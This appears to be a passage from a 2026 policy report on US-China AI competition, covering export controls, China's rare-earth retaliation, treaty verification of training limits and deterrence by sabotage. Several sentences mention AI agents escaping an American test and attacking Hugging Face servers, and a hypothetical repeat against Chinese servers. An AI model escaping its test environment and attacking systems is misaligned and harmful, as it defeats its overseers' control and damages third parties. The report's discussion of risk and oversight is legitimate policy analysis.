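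Better security at domestic developers can limit a rival without its consent, because theft can give the rival technology faster than its own fabs can. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. Like OpenAI's claims, these are self-reported, and a count of fixed problems doesn't show how many remain. Outside testing against a legal standard would provide better evidence.

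Limits on distillation work in a similar way. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic blamed the practice for Chinese companies' rapid progress, and the Trump administration has threatened sanctions over it. A domestic law could make American companies check who their large customers are and share information about suspicious accounts. Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem, though Amodei presents it as a national security threat. It is probably both, since the copied abilities can win customers and help with cyberattacks.

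Limits on how fast developers advance also leave a rival less to copy or steal. A limit only on public releases could reduce copying without restricting internal research, but it would also keep useful models from American customers.

The last route is for other governments and companies to follow a country's example, and the evidence for this is best within one country. SB 53 served as a model for New York's law on frontier AI, and Amodei argues that companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Governments also borrow from abroad. China's 2021 law on personal data took several ideas from European privacy law, although the two systems treat state surveillance very differently. Beijing might adopt American tests for loss of control if they helped it manage its own companies, but it would be much less likely to copy a slowdown that it saw as a plan to keep China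 behind.

### What a country can protect by itself

A country can prevent many of its own developers' accidents, whatever China does. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an American company's test, so American rules on isolating models, monitoring them and reporting failures could have reduced the risk. Making Chinese laboratories equally careful would not have helped. American rules could also reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control in an American laboratory, which would be just as dangerous if China had no AI industry.

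Domestic law can also reduce harm from the products people use within the country. It can require labels on synthetic media, protect children who use chatbots, and hold companies responsible for negligent medical advice or discriminatory hiring software. Foreign competition affects these harms only when people switch to foreign services. A regulator can then apply the same rules to those services if they have local offices, take local payments or appear in local app stores.

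Misuse by criminals is harder to prevent. Safeguards on American models stop some attackers now, but an attacker can later download a foreign open-weight model of the same ability and remove its safeguards. From its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI estimated that delay at about four months for cyber skills. In that time, software companies can use the stronger American models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. Four months is too short to prepare for engineered diseases, because hospitals need vaccines, equipment and trained staff.

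A country can't prevent a foreign laboratory from losing control of its own model, or a foreign army from using AI in a war. It can limit the damage with better network security, disease surveillance and military defenses. Its rules for domestic developers will not make foreign systems safer unless those rules affect what foreign developers can copy, steal or sell.

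## Retaliation and bargaining: what China's manufacturing lets it withhold

A strong industrial base also lets a rival stop selling goods that the regulating country needs. China did this several times between 2023 and 2025, and Washington suspended or dropped some of its own measures to restore supplies.

China's strongest leverage is in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into small, powerful magnets for car motors, missiles and factory machinery. The ore is fairly common, but the metals are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and runs the solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates the metals a little further. China mines 60 to 70 percent of the world's rare earths, refines about 90 percent and makes more than 90 percent of the strongest magnets.

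### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The list included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, and samarium, which goes into magnets for missiles and fighter jets. Officials issued licenses so slowly that the effect was close to a ban. Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell to 46 tons in May, 93 percent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, so Suzuki also had to stop making one of its models in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines.

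The two governments agreed in May to cut their tariffs, but Washington soon accused Beijing of still holding back magnets and restricted sales to China of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane. After more talks in June, magnet exports to the United States recovered to 353 tons that month, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July. By withholding magnets, China had got an American technology control lifted in about six weeks. However, Washington had imposed that control largely to get the magnets, so it was much easier to give up than the October 2022 chip rules would have been.

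The United States lost more in the next round. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. This would have made it much harder for a listed company to buy through a subsidiary. Ten days later, China added five more rare earths to its controls, along with refining equipment and know-how. It also claimed the right to require licenses for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Washington had long used the same approach in its foreign direct product rules. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

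Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China suspended its October rules for a year but kept the April licensing system. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period and halved a 20 percent tariff that it had justified by citing the fentanyl trade.

Both sets of rules are still suspended. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on November 9 that Beijing had extended its waivers by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until January 10, 2027, the day the truce now ends.

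China can also withhold more ordinary goods. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but nearly every car contains some, and Honda had to cut production in North America. Beijing let the exports resume after the Busan meeting. China's strength in mainstream chips and packaging gave it strong leverage in this dispute, though it does little to help Huawei make better AI processors.

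### Gallium, germanium and the November controls

China has required export licenses for gallium and germanium since August 2023. Gallium goes into radar and power electronics, and germanium into fiber optics and night-vision equipment. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which ammunition makers use. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

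Some Chinese metal still reached the United States despite the ban, much as restricted chips have reached China despite American controls. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months, and much of it probably came from China. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the truce, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

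The November 2026 rule on remote access tested the truce. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The suspension of the gallium ban was due to end on November 27, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it expire. Instead, on November 24, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Shortly afterward, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

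Beijing may have had several reasons to hold back. Xi was due to meet Trump again in December and faces a major Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and still had "many options". The short extension keeps those options open because both Chinese suspensions run out before February 17, the deadline for data centers that already serve large Chinese customers to get an American license.

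### The H20 and H200 as bargaining chips

In April 2025 Washington also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a slower chip designed to stay within the export limits. It reversed the ban three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of the trade deal over magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump a few days before the reversal, so lobbying may have mattered as much as the magnets.

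Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws. McGuire considered the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. In December 2025 Trump offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

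McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so these would equal three million H100e, more than three times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus.

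China imported almost no H200 chips at first. *Two Can Play at That Game*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026), reports that customs officers were told in January to block the H200, and that Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling it to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

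Beijing relented slightly in August and began approving H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licenses apparently allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

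Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $27,000, that is about 90,000 chips, or 3 percent of McGuire's three million. This estimate fits reports that several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. It is harder to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would have cost about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of those as sales, or the reported figure is too high.

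On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. As of early December, the United States still reviews applications for H200 licenses case by case, but Nvidia has stopped using the licenses it has. Rhodium Group treats an end to the licenses as only a scenario. Huang's return probably won't restore the old arrangement soon. Nanos and colleagues wrote on December 4 that "the status quo is not coming back".

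McGuire's explanation fits the H20 well, since a better offer followed. It fits the H200 less well, because Beijing kept most of those chips out for nearly a year while Chinese laboratories were short of computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks Beijing wants to build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so blocking the H200 can't have added much to its sales this year. But the block gives Chinese chipmakers reason to expect a protected market when their new factories open.

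Jordamøn argues that Washington's reversals taught Beijing not to rely on American chips. Beijing had long made the case for self-sufficiency, and the reversals can only have strengthened it. They also weaken Huang's argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on the United States, because Washington gains little leverage from chips that Beijing won't let its companies buy.

### How long each side's leverage lasts

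China's leverage works faster than a chip ban. A car factory uses up magnets every day and may have to stop within weeks if deliveries end. A chip ban mostly limits growth, because a data center can keep running for years on the chips it already has.

But rare-earth refineries are much easier to build than advanced chip factories. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to support a large new magnet factory for MP Materials, which owns the only major American rare-earth mine. The factory is due to open in 2028. Stockpiles could help until then, since the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting finished magnets or the motors that contain them.

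The main obstacle is price. Chinese refiners produce so much so cheaply that they can push a new competitor out of business. The mine's previous owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. The Defense Department therefore guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its main product, almost twice the market price at the time.

Japan's experience suggests that becoming fully independent of Chinese rare earths takes much longer than building one factory. China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan responded by investing in the Australian producer Lynas, in recycling, and in magnets that use less of them. A decade later, Japan still got about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent. The heavier ones, such as dysprosium, are the hardest to replace, and Lynas produced its first separated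 dysprosium only in 2025.

The United States could therefore ease the worst shortages by about 2028, but will probably remain vulnerable into the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project expects China to mass-produce its own DUV machines for 7-nanometer chips by the mid-2030s and EUV machines by the late 2030s. If both estimates are about right, American leverage over chipmaking will outlast Chinese leverage over rare earths by several years.

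Relying too heavily on that advantage would be risky. China dominates many other goods, including batteries and the ingredients of common medicines, so it could restrict one of those when rare earths give it less leverage. American leverage depends on a few products and on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which China can also threaten. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, the years before 2030 matter most, and both sides can do each other serious harm in that period.

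Huang's warning about controls also applies to Beijing. China's rare-earth restrictions led Washington to subsidize a competitor that markets had failed to support for years. China may have suspended its restrictions so often because foreign buyers have less reason to pay for replacements when it doesn't carry out its threats.

### Does retaliation show that the controls hurt?

The record does not show a close connection between the harm chip controls do to China and Beijing's response. Supporters of the controls can still argue, with some truth, that Beijing would not retaliate against measures that did it no harm.

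| American measure | Chinese response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory controls, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 day |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Protests, then a longer suspension of the gallium ban | About a week |

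China's decision to retaliate seems to depend at least as much on the state of the wider negotiations as on how much harm an American measure does. Its April 2025 restrictions, which disrupted the car industry on three continents, were a response to a tariff and had little to do with AI. The remote access rule threatens nearly a third of the computing power that Chinese firms were expected to have by the end of 2027, but Beijing has so far only protested, its weakest response to any of the four American measures.

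Beijing's requests are better evidence. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Huawei has had more trouble replacing this memory than any other component, and a government rarely uses its bargaining power to get something it can easily make at home.

It is just as hard to tell why Washington made its concessions. The truce also covers port fees and Chinese restrictions on more than two dozen American companies (Ma 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*), and China promised to buy American soybeans. The link between the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth controls is fairly clear, because the two governments suspended them together and have extended both suspensions to the same day. The H200 decision has too many possible causes to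 count as a Chinese victory. It followed the Busan summit, months of lobbying by Huang, and growing fears in Washington that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor.

China's leverage has so far weakened American controls without removing them. Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule, at least for now, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from fully enforcing the other controls. But the main limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in place through the rare-earth dispute, and Washington added the remote access rule during the truce. Domestic rules are much less likely to provoke retaliation, because a law like SB 53 takes nothing away from China.

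## Agreements and deterrence: ways to constrain a state that has its own factories

Export controls have little effect on a rival that can make all the chips it needs. Other governments can then constrain it only if it agrees to limits or fears what they will do if it goes ahead. Researchers have published designs for both approaches, but nobody has tried either on AI at scale, so the evidence comes from technical studies and the history of arms control.

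The most detailed design for an agreement is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward such systems, potentially for decades. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for any above 10²². It also bars anyone from keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

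That limit is very strict, since GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as much compute. Three other published proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty, and suggest starting with transparency measures. But even a mild rule would need much of the same monitoring. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that to check that a rival tests its strongest models before release, a government has to know which models the rival has trained.

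### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Each government would begin by declaring its advanced fabs, packaging plants and data centers. Others could check the list of fabs fairly well on their own, because an advanced fab is enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that nobody today could secretly build one capable of making frontier AI chips. If an agreement required some fabs to close, satellite images and electricity use could confirm the closures, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

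Inspectors would then count the chips, recording each one as it left the fab and following it through packaging to a registered data center. American inspectors similarly checked what left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988. TSMC and the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory could supply most of the records for Nvidia's chips, but inspectors would need access to SMIC and CXMT to track Huawei's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also take sample chips apart to check their performance.

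At the data centers, inspectors would compare the chips in the racks with the register and install tamper-proof cameras. They would also need the right to make challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places a government hasn't declared. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Satellite images and electricity records can help find undeclared data centers, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that this works only for large ones:

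| Size of data center | Continuous power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing unusual; the chips fit in a 12-meter container |

One automated search of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

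Checking workloads is the hardest step, because an operator could use declared chips to train a forbidden model. A simple log of jobs offers little protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could split one large training run into what look like several small ones. Inspectors would need the code, data and intermediate results to rerun parts of the work and check whether the results matched. If they reran a random 1 percent of the segments, an operator who had falsified 300 of them would escape detection about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

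They would also have to check that the declared jobs accounted for all the computing the chips had done, perhaps by using power meters to estimate the total. If a data center with 10,000 H100s ran for a month and its declared jobs accounted for only four-fifths of the computing, the remaining fifth would be enough for two training runs at MIRI's limit.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this checking. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could start on these three fairly quickly, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A determined state could probably get around the technical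 methods until engineers have done much more research and testing.

### How undeclared production becomes a hidden stock

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips because a few companies dominate the supply chain. That assumption is weaker for a state with its own factories, because the state controls both the factories and their records.

Suppose a country makes 1,000,000 H100e a year, slightly more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, and 45 percent of its dies work. The fab tells inspectors that only 40 percent work, reports the rest as scrap and secretly packages them. If the inspectors can measure yield only to within five percentage points, they can't disprove this. The fab has hidden 5/45 of its output, or 111,000 H100e a year. In general:

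hidden stock = chips missed at the start + yearly output × (error in yield ÷ true yield) × years

| Error in yield that inspectors can't rule out | Possible hidden stock after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 22,000 H100e | 67,000 H100e |
| 2 points | 44,000 H100e | 133,000 H100e |
| 5 points | 111,000 H100e | 333,000 H100e |

The table assumes that inspectors missed no chips at the start. Its figures are upper limits on the hidden stock, and inspectors would be just as uncertain if the country had hidden nothing. In the last row, after three years, they know only that the hidden stock is between zero and 333,000 H100e.

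*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses 100,000 H100e as the size of a large training run. That many chips, running for three months at 40 percent of their rated speed, could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. The hidden stock could therefore be enough for anywhere from zero to three such runs at once.

The chips missed at the start could matter even more. Epoch estimates that compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner.

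Inspectors could narrow the range by testing the scrapped dies and counting memory, which a cheating fab would also have to hide. The country would also need somewhere to run the chips. A single site with 100,000 H100e would draw at least 100 megawatts and be difficult to conceal, although Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a country could do it. The underwater study finds that a secret data center on the seabed is technically possible, but that an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

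An agreement covering only the largest training runs therefore looks much easier to verify than MIRI's. About 1,000 H100e could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, and a site that small might look like a supermarket. Better algorithms will also shrink the sites that inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, below the size that satellites can reliably detect. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which would be even harder to police.

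### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closest precedent for inspecting a large civilian industry. Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics and ink. Member states declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and an international organization in The Hague inspects about 240 industrial sites a year. To protect trade secrets, companies can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. AI companies would want similar protection for their models.

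The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared weapons but less well for hidden ones. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none ever has. A government that demands one and finds nothing may embarrass itself and invite a similar demand in return.

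AI would be easier to inspect than chemical weapons in one respect, because there are thousands of chemical plants and only a handful of advanced fabs. But a chip keeps no trace of the models it has trained, whereas inspectors can find traces of chemicals weeks later. The great powers also gave up little of military value when they renounced chemical weapons. The United States and China consider advanced AI essential to their future power, so they would have much more reason to cheat.

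### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could deter a rival without its consent by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that countries have strong reason to stop a rival's project if it is close to building AI that would let the rival dominate them, or if it might lose control of its AI. Large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage because they depend on big data centers and reliable power. Each country should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and decide not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

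A government would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly spoil training runs or damage chips. If that failed, it could use cyberattacks to disable power stations or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The proposal recommends that governments make these steps clear to each other in advance and build data centers far from cities. It also calls for strict chip controls alongside deterrence.

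The threat of sabotage has to be very credible because the potential gain is so large. Suppose a government thinks it would gain ten times as much from dominance as it would lose from a failed bid. It will be tempted to try unless it believes sabotage has at least a 10 in 11 chance (about 91 percent) of succeeding.

One problem with the proposal is that a bid for dominance is harder to recognize than a missile launch. AI improves in many small steps, and the same data center can serve ordinary customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, the advance that should provoke sabotage under the proposal may be close, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said what it would treat as a bid for dominance.

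Escalation is a more serious danger, since both countries have nuclear weapons and bombing a data center would mean attacking the other's territory. Secret sabotage is less provocative, but training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might blame a rival for a software fault or miss a warning that the rival meant to send.

Governments would have to make these decisions using uncertain intelligence. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that an American analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026 and got the false answer that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment.

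Sabotage would also do less lasting damage to a country that makes its own chips. At its estimated 2026 output, Huawei could replace the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in about six weeks. China could spread its chips over many smaller sites or put them underground, and keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. Attacking the fabs would set China back much further, because it can't yet replace its best lithography machines. But Beijing would probably regard such an attack as an act of war.

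The nuclear record suggests that it is hard to deter strong states with threats of sabotage or attack. A computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969. Neither country attacked, although China was far weaker then than it is now.

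An agreement could make it clearer which actions would trigger a deterrent response. MIRI's draft treaty would let members disrupt a dangerous AI project if diplomacy and sanctions failed. Bombing a data center would still be extremely dangerous, but the government that owned it would know which rule it had broken.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are still far from agreeing to any limit on AI training. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The texts they published don't restrict what either country may build. The two versions are almost identical, except that Washington's calls AI "super intelligence",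 as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

A hotline could still be useful. If another group of agents escaped from an American test and attacked Chinese servers, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the governments first have to agree on when to use the channel. Huxiu reported in late September that they had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. In mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

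Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would be a modest step toward verification, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure what a model can do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips and remote access. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports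 Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but mentions no military commitment. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that principle to other weapons. Neither account describes a way to verify compliance.

The two governments' public positions differ most on international rules. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent wants cooperation on shared risks but says American laboratories must keep their lead. Xi has called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, while his government objects to American chip restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

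### Would export controls help or hurt an agreement?

Amodei, whose plan relies on both negotiations and export controls, has praised the new hotline. The argument for combining the two is that a country short of chips has more to gain from a deal. Beijing asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so Washington has something to offer. Controls on chipmaking machines could also make an agreement easier to verify, because inspectors would have fewer Chinese fabs to watch.

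But controls can create distrust, as the Chinese reaction to Amodei's plan suggests. Stan reported that Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people say AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Beijing takes that view, it will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors near its laboratories. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and years of smuggling and sanctions give both more reason to do so.

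Controls can also make chips harder to count. When a Chinese company lawfully buys an Nvidia chip, the seller keeps a record of it. Smuggled chips have no reliable record, and only China controls the records of Huawei chips. As China relies more on its own supply chain, any agreement will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

Leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to trade it. According to Huxiu, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said before the September agreement that chip controls were not on the agenda. So far, Washington has eased its chip restrictions in exchange for magnets and other trade concessions, and has asked for nothing on AI safety.

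Baker and colleagues suggest that if a buyer could prove how it used its chips, the United States might be able to replace some of its blanket bans with sales under inspection. China would get better chips, and inspectors would know where those chips were. But China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, so Washington would have to limit the sales and deliver them in stages.

Controls on chipmaking machines look more helpful to an agreement than a permanent ban on chips, because they limit the number of factories inspectors have to watch and leave the United States able to offer chips in return. Those chips will be worth less to China as Huawei's output grows, so the United States has a better chance of trading them for China's consent in the next few years than in the 2030s.
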